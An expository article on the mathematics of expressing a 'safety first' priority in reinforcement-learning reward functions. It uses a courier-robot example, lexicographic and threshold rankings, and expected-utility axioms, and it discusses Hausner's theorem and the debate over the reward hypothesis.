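# Expressing "safety first" through reward functions in reinforcement learning

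## What it means for a reward function to express "safety first"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical signal, the reward. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards behaviour that brings in more reward on average. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and leaves the learning algorithm to work out what the agent should do in each situation.

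Many designers want safety to outrank the task. For example, a self-driving car should not accept a higher chance of a collision to save a minute, or should at least accept no increase beyond some small fixed limit. A reward function, which gives the agent a single number per step, can often express this priority in the sense of making the safest policy optimal, since a large enough penalty for accidents is often sufficient. But it usually cannot express the priority in the stronger sense of ranking all policies in safety-first order. Outside a few degenerate cases, no single reward function reproduces that ranking.

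### The decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) divides the MDP into the environment (states, actions, transitions and starting distribution) and the objective (reward and discount). This division is useful here because the question is always what a designer can achieve by changing only the objective.

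The example used throughout is a courier robot that has a parcel to deliver and makes one decision. A shortcut has a 10% chance of an accident, which earns 0 points; otherwise the parcel arrives and earns 10. A detour delivers the parcel without risk for 6 points. Staying put earns 0 points and carries no risk. The robot can also randomise, taking the shortcut with probability $p$, the detour with probability $d$, and staying put the rest of the time.

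A **policy**, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The courier's policy is the pair $(p, d)$. Most of the theory concerns stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, though a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far.

A **history**, or trajectory, is the record of one run, written $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. The courier has four possible histories: a delivery by the shortcut, an accident on the shortcut, a delivery by the detour, and an uneventful day at the depot.

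The **return** of a history is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points that arrive three steps from now count for about 7.3. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. The courier decides only once, so discounting doesn't affect that example.

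The **expected return** of a policy, written $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}[G(\xi)]$, is its average return over randomness in the environment and in the policy's own choices. The shortcut has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$, the detour 6, and staying put 0. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability $p$ and the detour with probability $d$ has an expected return of $9p + 6d$. An agent that maximises expected task points therefore takes the shortcut.

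The last of the basic notions is less familiar and does much of the work in the proofs. The **occupancy measure** of a policy lists, for every possible step, the discounted number of times the policy can expect to make it:

$$m_\pi(s, a, s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ s_{t+1} = s').$$

In an infinite run, the entries of the occupancy measure $m_\pi$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these entries, $J(\pi) = \sum R(s,a,s')\, m_\pi(s,a,s')$. The courier's entries are $0.9p$ for shortcut deliveries, $0.1p$ for accidents, $d$ for detours and $1 - p - d$ for days at the depot, with rewards of 10, 0, 6 and 0. Because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, a policy whose occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others has an expected return halfway between theirs, whatever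 the reward function.

All this assumes a **Markov reward**, which depends only on the latest step. A **history-based reward** may depend on everything so far. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives practical reasons for studying Markov rewards: they are standard in the field, they match the ordinary idea of how much a state of affairs is immediately worth, and history-based rewards may be very hard to learn from because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

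### Orderings that put safety first

Suppose the designer can score every policy twice, with $J_{\text{safe}}$ for safety (say, the probability of no accident) and $J_{\text{task}}$ for the task. The **safety-first ranking** places $\pi$ above $\pi'$ when

$$J_{\text{safe}}(\pi) > J_{\text{safe}}(\pi'), \quad \text{or} \quad J_{\text{safe}}(\pi) = J_{\text{safe}}(\pi') \ \text{and} \ J_{\text{task}}(\pi) > J_{\text{task}}(\pi').$$

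Mathematicians call such an ordering lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters agree. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it for any number of rewards, ranked by priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses the two-level version above, with the probability of safety first.

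The safety-first ranking puts the courier's detour first, staying at the depot second and the shortcut last. The detour and the depot are equally safe, so the detour ranks higher because it earns more points. The shortcut has the highest task score but ranks last because it is the only option with any risk. The rule is just as strict for randomised policies. A courier that takes the detour 99% of the time and the shortcut 1% of the time averages 6.03 points but has an accident once in a thousand runs, so it ranks below a courier that never leaves the depot.

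*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) puts "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" at the top of a strict hierarchy, above any user request, so a robot may refuse to drive out for coffee if the trip would break a higher rule. *LexiSafe* (2026) reports training agents with crashes ranked first, speed second and reward third, and also with crashes and speed swapped. But a delivery company has to accept some one-in-a-million risks to deliver anything. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that the ordering only suits goals that cannot be traded off at all, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

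The **threshold ranking** is the usual way to relax the rule. The designer fixes a level $c$ and ranks every policy with $J_{\text{safe}} \ge c$ above every policy below it. Among the policies that reach $c$, only the task score counts. Skalse and Abate's version ranks policies below $c$ by safety alone. With a limit of 5% on accidents, the courier may take the shortcut up to half the time. The best policy then chooses between the shortcut and the detour by a fair coin flip, which averages 7.5 points and reaches the accident limit. The safety-first ranking places this policy below not moving at all.

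*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a closely related ordering from control engineering. Each rule has its own limit and its own measure of risk $q$, which can be an average, a worst case, or the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. Policies are compared by their excess risk, $\max(q - \text{limit},\, 0)$, and lower-priority rules decide between policies with the same excess. In a highway merge, for example, avoiding a collision outranks keeping a three-second gap. If the limit is set to zero, excess risk becomes plain risk and the ordering reduces to the safety-first ranking.

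Both differ from a constrained MDP, a decision problem in which one expected return is maximised while others must stay within set limits. A constrained MDP identifies the best policy among those that respect the limits, but it does not rank the policies that break them, and it has no solution if every policy does. In that case, the threshold ranking still selects the least unsafe policy.

The remaining ordering compares outcomes instead of policies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) ranks a crash below staying parked with the engine idling, and ranks that below a successful drive. This gives three tiers, from worst to best: harm, safe inaction, and safe completion of the task. The paper uses this ordering to check reward functions because hardly anyone would dispute it. Most of the published driving rewards it tested failed checks of this kind.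 The courier's task points fail too, since an accident and a day at the depot both earn 0.

Ranking the three tiers of outcomes doesn't determine how to choose between gambles over them, which is harder. The shortcut leads to the top tier 90% of the time and the bottom tier 10% of the time, while staying put always leads to the middle tier. The safety-first ranking favours staying put. Under a threshold ranking, the choice depends on whether a 10% chance of the bottom tier is within its limit, and under a reward function, it depends on the size of the reward assigned to each tier.

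### Three strengths of "express"

Abel and colleagues separate the question of what the designer's task is from the question of whether a reward can convey it to the agent. The reward hypothesis claims that maximising one cumulative reward can capture every goal, and they point out that the hypothesis can't be settled until someone defines "task". Three meanings of "task" matter for safety.

| Sense of "express" | What the reward must achieve | For the courier |
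|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | No policy has a higher expected return than the desired one | The detour comes out on top |
| Acceptable set | All acceptable policies share the highest expected return, and every other policy falls short of it | If all riskless behaviour is acceptable, then the detour, staying put and every mixture of the two tie at the top |
| Full ranking | Expected return orders all policies exactly as the designer does, ties included | Less use of the shortcut always scores higher; at equal use of it, more detours score higher |

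The optimal-policy sense is easy to satisfy. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can make any deterministic stationary policy optimal by giving 0 for the action the policy would choose and −1 for any other. This has little practical use, because the designer must already know the right action in every state. A more useful version keeps the task reward and adds a penalty for failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies when the resulting optimum is safe. It also matters whether the desired policy is the *only* optimum, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including dangerous ones.

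Abel and colleagues study two versions of the acceptable-set sense. They treat the one in the table as standard. In the looser one, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable policy, so the detour may earn more than staying put if both earn more than the shortcut. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks when a single reward, or a list of several, can set the acceptable policies above the rest.

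Whether a reward function can express "safety first" can depend on whether policies may be random. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, and the courier has just three of those. If random choices are allowed, the courier has infinitely many policies, and a reward that orders the original three correctly may still order the random ones incorrectly.

The full-ranking sense is the strictest, since a reward can put the right policy on top and still order the others badly. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook grid world that contains a goal square and a fire. If the task is simply to reach the goal as fast as possible, walking into the fire and standing still at the start are both just failures, but the difference between them is most of what matters for safety.

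The main reason to require a reward function to rank even unwanted policies correctly is that training often ends at one of them. Skalse and Abate note that finding the best overall policy is typically infeasible in problems like robotics, so a reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that the algorithm might actually produce. Subramani and colleagues make the same argument and add that a full ranking contains strictly more information than a set of acceptable policies, so it can reveal differences that coarser tests miss. The ranking also matters during training because, as Knox and colleagues describe, many algorithms alternate between evaluating the current policy and choosing a new one, and nearly all of those comparisons involve suboptimal policies.

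Consider two half-trained couriers. The first takes the shortcut 20% of the time and the detour otherwise, averaging 6.6 points with a 2% chance of an accident. The second takes the shortcut 1% of the time and otherwise stays at the depot, averaging 0.09 points with a 0.1% chance of an accident. The second ranks higher under safety first because it is less likely to have an accident. A reward function under which always taking the detour is optimal may still give the first courier a higher score. If training stops at that courier, the safe optimum does nothing to prevent its accidents.

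The standard can also be too harsh. A reward fails if it misorders even one pair of policies, including pairs that no algorithm would ever visit and pairs whose risks differ by one part in a billion. Some rewards may therefore work well even when a proof shows that none gives the full ranking. Such a proof also does not measure how far the best available reward falls short. Skalse and Abate list a bound on that shortfall as an open problem.

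### One known environment or every environment

A designer who knows the courier robot's town can make the detour optimal with a simple reward function that subtracts a point for taking the shortcut and gives a positive reward only for taking the detour. But if the same robot is moved to a town where the shortcut is a quiet lane and the detour crosses a motorway, the reward function still favours the detour, and the robot goes into traffic. Penalising accidents instead of a route transfers better, because the designer wants to avoid accidents in both towns, but the size of the penalty needed may depend on how likely accidents are on the local routes.

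Results about expressibility differ in whether a single reward must work across several environments, and this affects how much they prove. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such a reward for a finite collection of environments whenever one exists. They also prove that sometimes none exists, even though the task can be expressed in each environment separately with a different reward. In that case, the designer has to know in advance which environment the agent will operate in.

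Skalse and Abate think that tailoring a reward function heavily to its environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent pursue a task in an environment that is not fully known. Shakerinava and colleagues also want to keep the specification separate from the environment's mechanics, but they allow that a simple scalar reward (a single number rather than a list) may be enough when the environment is known and never changes.

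A reward that makes the courier safe in one town may not do so in the next. But if no reward can produce the desired ranking even in one town that the designer knows exactly, then no single reward can produce it in every town. Skalse and Abate prove their results on safety-first and threshold rankings in this stronger form, with the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount all fixed beforehand, so a designer can't avoid them by learning more about the environment.

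## Proofs from axioms: which preferences over histories one reward can represent

A designer can have preferences before choosing an environment. The courier's owner can decide how bad an accident is compared with an idle day, and how much risk a delivery justifies, before choosing a town. Only some patterns of preference match the expected return of a reward function. One family of proofs identifies these patterns using axioms, which are general conditions on preferences.

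### The reward hypothesis and the four axioms

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than affirming or refuting it.

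Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions on finite histories, which economists call lotteries. $A \succsim B$ means that lottery $A$ is at least as good as $B$, $A \succ B$ that it is strictly better, and $A \sim B$ that they are equally good. The mixture $pA + (1-p)B$ draws a history from $A$ with probability $p$ and from $B$ otherwise. A policy and an environment together produce a lottery at each history length, so preferences over lotteries also rank policies. They count one policy as at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good at every history length beyond some point.

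John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for such preferences in the 1940s:

- Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$. The owner may be indifferent, but can't lack a view.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- Independence: for any $C$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$. An owner who prefers the detour to staying put must still prefer it if a coin toss sends the robot down the shortcut half the time in either case.
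- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then some $p$ between 0 and 1 (both included) makes $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$.

Their theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$, giving each history a number, such that

$$A \succsim B \iff \mathbb{E}_{h \sim A}[u(h)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim B}[u(h)].$$

Only the zero point and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof in the language Lean 4.

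Suppose there are finitely many histories, with a best one $b$ and a worst one $w$. By continuity, each history $h$ has a probability $u(h)$ at which the owner is indifferent between getting $h$ for certain and a gamble that yields $b$ with that probability and $w$ otherwise. Without continuity, some history might have no such probability, and this construction would give it no utility. By independence, replacing every history in a lottery with its equivalent gamble leaves the lottery equally good. The result is a gamble between $b$ and $w$ alone, in which the chance of $b$ is the average of $u$ over the original lottery. The larger that chance, the better the lottery. For example, if the owner is indifferent between an idle day and a gamble with a 90% chance of a delivery and a 10% chance of an accident, then an idle day has a utility of 0.9 on a scale from accident (0) to delivery (1).

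*Math for AI safety* (2026) defends the transitivity axiom with the standard argument that an agent with cyclical preferences will pay to trade its way around the cycle and end up poorer than it began. The other axioms need separate defences, which matters for the dispute below.

### From a utility to a reward

A utility function grades a whole history, while a reinforcement learner receives a number at each step. Bowling and colleagues bridge the gap by paying the agent for each change in utility. If the history so far is $h$ and the next step is $t$, the reward is

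$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history extended by that step. Adding up these rewards without discounting cancels every intermediate term and leaves the utility of the final history minus the utility of the empty one. That last number is the same for all histories, so it has no effect on any comparison. Every preference relation that satisfies the four axioms therefore has a history-based reward.

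The reward can be difficult to compute because it may require memory of earlier steps. Suppose the owner assigns 10 points to delivering a parcel unopened and none to delivering it opened. The reward for handing over the parcel depends on whether the robot opened it, perhaps hundreds of steps earlier. Here it is enough to remember one fact, but in general the reward may depend on every detail of the past. With ten possible steps at each moment, there are $10^{20}$ histories of length twenty. Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute such a reward, and *Math for AI safety* counts the assumption of unlimited computation as a serious drawback of the classical theory.

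A Markov reward needs a further axiom. To state it, Bowling and colleagues first show that preferences can express differences in strength without any numbers. Suppose the owner prefers $A$ to $B$ by $\alpha$ times as much as $C$ to $D$. In terms of utility,

$$u(A) - u(B) = \alpha\,\bigl(u(C) - u(D)\bigr).$$

Moving the negative terms across and dividing by $1+\alpha$ turns each side into the expected utility of a mixture, so the equation amounts to an indifference between two lotteries:

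$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}A + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}D \ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}B + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}C.$$

Now let the stronger or weaker preference be the same choice after a delay. Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery in which step $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. The axiom of temporal $\gamma$-indifference requires each step $t$ to have a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

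$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

Putting $t$ in front of any two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by $\gamma(t)$. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, the owner doesn't care which of two equally likely histories has the extra step in front of it.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function with $u = 0$ for the empty history and

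$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is the discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount may vary from step to step. If $A$ is a history $h$ and $B$ is the empty history, the axiom becomes $u(t \cdot h) + 0 = u(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, and naming $u(t)$ the reward $r(t)$ gives the formula. Conversely, the formula makes $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$ equal to $r(t)$ for every lottery $A$, so the expressions for $A$ and $B$ are equal, and rearranging gives the axiom. Bowling and colleagues also formalised the theorem in Lean 4 and give an algorithm that recovers the reward and discount by comparing only histories of one or two steps.

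The parcel example violates the new axiom once the robot has something else to do. Suppose recharging is worth 1 point whether or not the robot has opened the parcel, and opening it is worth 0 in itself. The factor for opening would have to be 0, because opening the parcel cuts the value of a delivery from 10 to 0, but it would also have to be 1, because the value of recharging stays at 1. No Markov reward fits, though one would if the observations included a flag for an opened parcel. One of the two types of counterexample that Abel and colleagues raised against Markov rewards violates the same axiom.

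### Why strict priority has no utility

The ranking of sure outcomes that Knox and colleagues use, with harm below safe inaction and safe inaction below safe success, never causes trouble. Any three increasing numbers represent it. The choice of numbers also sets an exchange rate, however. Let success be worth 10, inaction 0 and harm $-x$. A gamble with a chance $q$ of harm and otherwise success breaks even with inaction when

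$$10(1-q) - xq = 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q = \frac{10}{10 + x}.$$

With $x = 90$, the agent will accept up to a 10% chance of harm rather than do nothing. The limit falls to 1% with $x = 990$ and to one in a million with $x$ at about ten million, but it stays above zero for any finite $x$.

An owner who refuses to trade any risk of harm for task gain needs it to be zero. No utility function can represent this preference. To prove this, let $A$ be a guaranteed delivery, $B$ a guaranteed idle day and $C$ a guaranteed accident, so that $A \succ B \succ C$.

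1. If $p < 1$, the mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ carries some risk of an accident, so it ranks below $B$.
2. If $p = 1$, the mixture is simply $A$, which ranks above $B$.
3. So no $p$ makes the mixture tie with $B$. Continuity fails, and by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem there is no utility function.

Shakerinava and colleagues give this argument for any outcome that satisfies their Safety First axiom, under which a lottery with any chance of that outcome is worse than every safe lottery.

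Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help, because each finite history still gets a total, and averaging those totals would give the utility function that the proof rules out. The failure occurs only if the owner also cares about the task. If all safe outcomes were equally good, $A$ and $B$ would tie, $p = 1$ would be a break-even point, and minus the probability of an accident would serve as the utility. A single number can represent concern for safety alone or for the task alone, but not both with safety in strict priority.

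The safety-first ranking does satisfy the other three axioms. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the gaps in accident probability and expected points by the same factor, so neither reverses. Hausner showed in the 1950s that preferences of this kind have a utility made of several numbers compared in order.

### Why a limit on risk breaks two axioms

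A threshold ranking is more moderate than strict priority, but it departs further from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this with an agent that acts twice, choosing L or R each time. Each of the four histories has two totals, one for the task and one for a second quantity whose expected value must not be negative.

| History | Task total | Constrained total |
|---|---:|---:|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
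| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | +1 |

Any lottery that meets the constraint ranks above any that doesn't, and lotteries that meet it rank by their expected task total. Let $A$ be an even chance of RL or RR, and let $B$ be LL for certain. The constrained total of $A$ averages 0, which is just enough, while that of $B$ is −1. So $A \succ B$. Now mix each of them half and half with RR:

- $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 RR$ has an expected task total of ¼ and an expected constrained total of ½.
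- $\tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 RR$ has an expected task total of ½ and an expected constrained total of 0.

Both mixtures meet the constraint, and the one containing $B$ scores higher on the task. The preference has reversed, which independence forbids.

The courier does the same under a 5% limit on accidents. Staying put ranks above the shortcut, because the shortcut's 10% risk exceeds the limit. But suppose a fair coin decides whether the courier takes the detour or follows the original choice. Mixing the detour with the shortcut averages 7.5 points at exactly 5% risk, while mixing it with staying put averages only 3 points, so the shortcut mix ranks higher. The ranking reverses because the detour has no risk, which brings the shortcut mix's average risk down to the limit.

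The paper's example for continuity contains two errors. It keeps $A$ as above, takes $B$ to be an even chance of LR or RR, and takes $C$ to be RR, which it describes as breaking the constraint. But RR has a constrained total of +1, so it satisfies the constraint. Its task total is 0, the same as that of $B$, so $B$ and $C$ tie and $p = 0$ is a break-even point. The last step also swaps $A$ and $B$. It compares $A$ with mixtures of $B$ and $C$, whereas the axiom concerns $B$ and mixtures of $A$ and $C$.

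Replacing $C$ with LR fixes the example. $A$ and $B$ both have an expected constrained total of 0, and $A$ has the higher expected task total, ½ against 0. LR has a constrained total of −1, so $A \succ B \succ C$. The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ has an expected constrained total of $-(1-p)$, which is negative for every $p$ below 1, so the mixture ranks below $B$. At $p = 1$ the mixture is $A$, which ranks above $B$. No value of $p$ therefore makes the mixture and $B$ equally good, and the paper's conclusion holds. LL or RL would work equally well as $C$.

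Continuity fails even when the constraint has slack, so the failure doesn't depend on the exact zero in $A$'s constrained total. Under the 5% limit, a courier that takes the shortcut 40% of the time and the detour otherwise averages 7.2 points at 4% risk. If we mix in a small chance of a certain accident, the mixture still averages over 7.1 points and beats the detour's 6 as long as total risk stays within 5%. Once risk passes 5%, the mixture ranks below the detour, without ever tying with it.

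### Irrational goals or a narrow hypothesis

If a goal breaks one of the theorems' axioms, one can either fault the goal or conclude that the reward hypothesis leaves out goals that people reasonably have.

Bowling and colleagues make the best case against threshold goals. They introduce a condition called sequential consistency, which requires that the better way to continue from a given history not depend on alternative pasts that didn't happen. Constrained MDPs violate this condition. Suppose the courier's coin has just landed on "shortcut". The shortcut carries a 10% risk, which breaks the limit when judged from this moment, so the courier should stay put. Under the original plan, however, the shortcut is acceptable because the coin might have landed on "detour". The right choice now therefore depends on a safe trip the courier will never make. Bowling and colleagues allow that someone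 might reject independence, but they think sequential consistency is much harder to reject.

The charge doesn't apply to the strict safety-first ranking. The ranking satisfies independence, which implies sequential consistency. It also contains no cycles, so the argument about paying to trade in circles doesn't apply. It violates only continuity, and calling it irrational for that reason assumes that enough benefit can outweigh any harm, which its defenders deny. The more serious objection is practical, since a delivery company can't avoid every tiny risk.

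Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue that a single reward is general enough to represent weighted combinations of objectives and various attitudes to risk, and they treat multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that scalar reward is the special case, since a single number is a list of length one. They also note that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering and that no weighting will favour certain compromises between objectives. They would advise against using a single reward even if it did lead to general intelligence, because of the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

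Vamplew and colleagues are right about lexicographic orderings. A weighted combination is the same as the penalty calculation above, and with any finite weight the agent will accept some risk. But this is a weaker objection to Silver and colleagues than it first appears. They hypothesise that abilities such as perception and language arise from maximising some reward in a rich environment, and they explicitly separate this from Sutton's claim that a reward can express every goal. An agent could become highly capable by maximising a reward that fails to express its designer's safety priorities. That possibility is a safety concern about scalar rewards, whatever their merits as a route to intelligence.

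More recent work mostly accepts the theorem and questions the axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that expressing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to satisfy all five axioms, whether or not they suit it. They doubt completeness, since happiness and justice may not be comparable, and note that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that an animal's drives act more like minimum standards than like quantities to maximise, because its temperature and acidity have lethal limits. Foraging while keeping risk within a survival budget is a constrained MDP, and they conclude that no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent such a goal.

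Goals of this form occur in biology, which is a good reason not to exclude them from a definition of goals. It is weaker evidence that a designer should copy them, since an animal may have limits of this kind and still plan inconsistently. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as one of several languages for goals. They add that Bowling and colleagues' rule for deriving preferences over policies from preferences over outcomes is one reasonable choice among others.

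### Lotteries that the environment never offers

The axioms apply to every conceivable lottery. The proof against strict priority, for example, compares an idle day with mixtures of delivery and accident at every possible probability. A particular environment may contain only a few lotteries, and a reward may order those correctly even if the preferences violate an axiom somewhere in the full set.

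The courier without a coin has only three policies. If an accident gives −100 points and the other rewards stay the same, the detour still earns 6 and staying put 0, while the shortcut now averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$. Expected return then ranks the three policies in the safety-first order, even though no utility function represents that order over lotteries in general. An impossibility proof applies to one known town only if that town offers the options the proof relies on.

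In some very small environments, the best policy under a constraint is random. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes one with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns 0 on both the task and a constrained quantity, or move right, which earns +1 on the task and −1 on the constrained quantity. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns +1 on both. Suppose that only the first step counts, the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4, and the constrained quantity must average at least 0. The best policy then moves from left to right with probability 1/3. It averages 1/2 on the task, twice as much as never moving. Always moving would break the constraint.

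No single reward function can make the right policy here the only optimal one, because every reward function in a finite MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy, and the right policy has to randomise. For example, suppose a designer combines the two quantities by adding $\lambda$ times the constrained quantity to the task reward. Moving from left to right then earns $1 - \lambda$, and staying earns 0. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent always moves and violates the constraint, and if it is above 1, the agent never moves. At $\lambda = 1$ all policies tie, so the learning algorithm may settle on one that violates the constraint.

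## Proofs from axioms: ranking safety first with two-part rewards

The safety-first ranking violates continuity, which rules out a single-number utility. The ranking can still have a utility with two numbers, one for safety and one for the task, compared in that order. A designer can turn this utility into a two-part reward that the agent receives at each step.

### Hausner's theorem

In 1954 Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility theory without continuity. Suppes (1955), reviewing the collection *Decision Processes*, in which Hausner's chapter appeared, counted it among the contributions with definitive results. The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are utility functions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ such that

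$$A \succsim B \iff \bigl(\mathbb{E}_A[u_1],\, \mathbb{E}_A[u_2],\, \dots\bigr) \ \ge_{\text{lex}}\ \bigl(\mathbb{E}_B[u_1],\, \mathbb{E}_B[u_2],\, \dots\bigr).$$

The symbol $\ge_{\text{lex}}$ means that the first entry in which the two lists differ decides the comparison.

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) sketches a proof for $n$ possible outcomes that shows where the entries come from. A lottery's probabilities sum to 1, so any $n-1$ of them determine the lottery, and it can be treated as a point in $n-1$ dimensions.

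1. Whenever $A \succ B$, draw an arrow from $B$ to $A$. By independence, the directions of these arrows form a convex cone, and no arrow has length zero.
2. Some flat surface through the origin has every arrow either on one side of it or lying within it. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives $u_1$, which settles every preference whose arrow leaves the surface.
3. The arrows within the surface are preferences between lotteries that tie on $u_1$. They occupy fewer dimensions, so the same step gives $u_2$, and so on until no arrows are left.

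The courier's lotteries over three outcomes (accident, idle day, delivery) fill a triangle. Every arrow points either towards a lower chance of an accident or, along a line of constant accident probability, towards a higher chance of a delivery. The first entry is therefore the chance of avoiding an accident, and the second is the chance of a delivery. If the owner's preferences were continuous, a single round would be enough.

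Economists used such lists for safety long before reinforcement learning researchers did. Blume and colleagues describe an example by John Chipman in which an investor may go bankrupt or end up with one of several positive levels of wealth. The first entry is 0 for bankruptcy and 1 otherwise, and the second is wealth. This investor minimises the chance of bankruptcy, and considers expected wealth only when two portfolios have exactly the same chance of bankruptcy.

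### How many entries the list needs

Each round of the proof uses up at least one dimension, so $n$ outcomes need at most $n-1$ entries. That bound doesn't apply when there are infinitely many outcomes. Shakerinava and colleagues still restate Hausner's theorem with a finite number of entries in every case, and apply it to event sequences of any length, of which there are infinitely many.

The restatement is too strong. Blume and colleagues note that infinitely many outcomes may require infinitely many entries. In *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, Nakamura (2000) likewise reads Hausner's axioms as guaranteeing a finite list only if the space of lotteries has finite dimension. In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) prove that the levels of priority can form any ordering, including infinite ones.

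A counterexample needs only one kind of event. Suppose a robot makes $N$ deliveries in its working life. Its owner cares first about the chance of at least one delivery, then about the chance of at least two, and so on. The utility is the endless list

$$\bigl(\Pr(N \ge 1),\ \Pr(N \ge 2),\ \Pr(N \ge 3),\ \dots\bigr).$$

These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, as well as memorylessness, the extra axiom that Shakerinava and colleagues use for sequences. Under memorylessness, putting the same event before two lotteries must either preserve the preference between them or, if the event ends the run, make all lotteries tie. Adding a delivery at the start puts a 1 at the front of every list and moves the other entries back one place, so the order stays the same. But no finite list can represent these preferences, because each level outweighs the next at any odds, and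 two levels that shared an entry would trade against each other at some finite rate.

Guaranteeing a finite list requires another axiom. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* sorts preferences into classes of comparable strength and shows that these classes account for the levels of the list. Nakamura's axiom limits the number of levels directly by forbidding any chain of more than $n$ preferences in which each outweighs the next whatever the odds. For $n = 1$, it reduces to a form of continuity.

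The mistake doesn't affect the safety results below, because their proof builds the two entries directly. It also doesn't affect sequences with a fixed discount and a finite set of events. Every sequence's utility is then a discounted sum of the same few reward lists, so the number of entries can't exceed the number of events.

### The Safety First axiom

Shakerinava and colleagues treat one outcome, $o^\dagger$, as unsafe, such as an accident. They assume completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, but continuity only for lotteries that exclude $o^\dagger$. Their Safety First axiom ranks any lottery with some chance of $o^\dagger$ below every lottery that excludes it. They also assume that at least one safe outcome is better than another, since otherwise the owner would have no task in mind.

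Any lottery then has the form

$$[\alpha, p] = (1-\alpha)\,o^\dagger + \alpha\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of safety and $p$ is the lottery over safe outcomes that the agent faces if no accident happens. The courier's shortcut has $\alpha = 0.9$, with $p$ a certain delivery. The central lemma is that

$$[\alpha, p] \succsim [\beta, q] \iff \alpha > \beta, \ \text{ or } \ \alpha = \beta \text{ and } p \succsim q.$$

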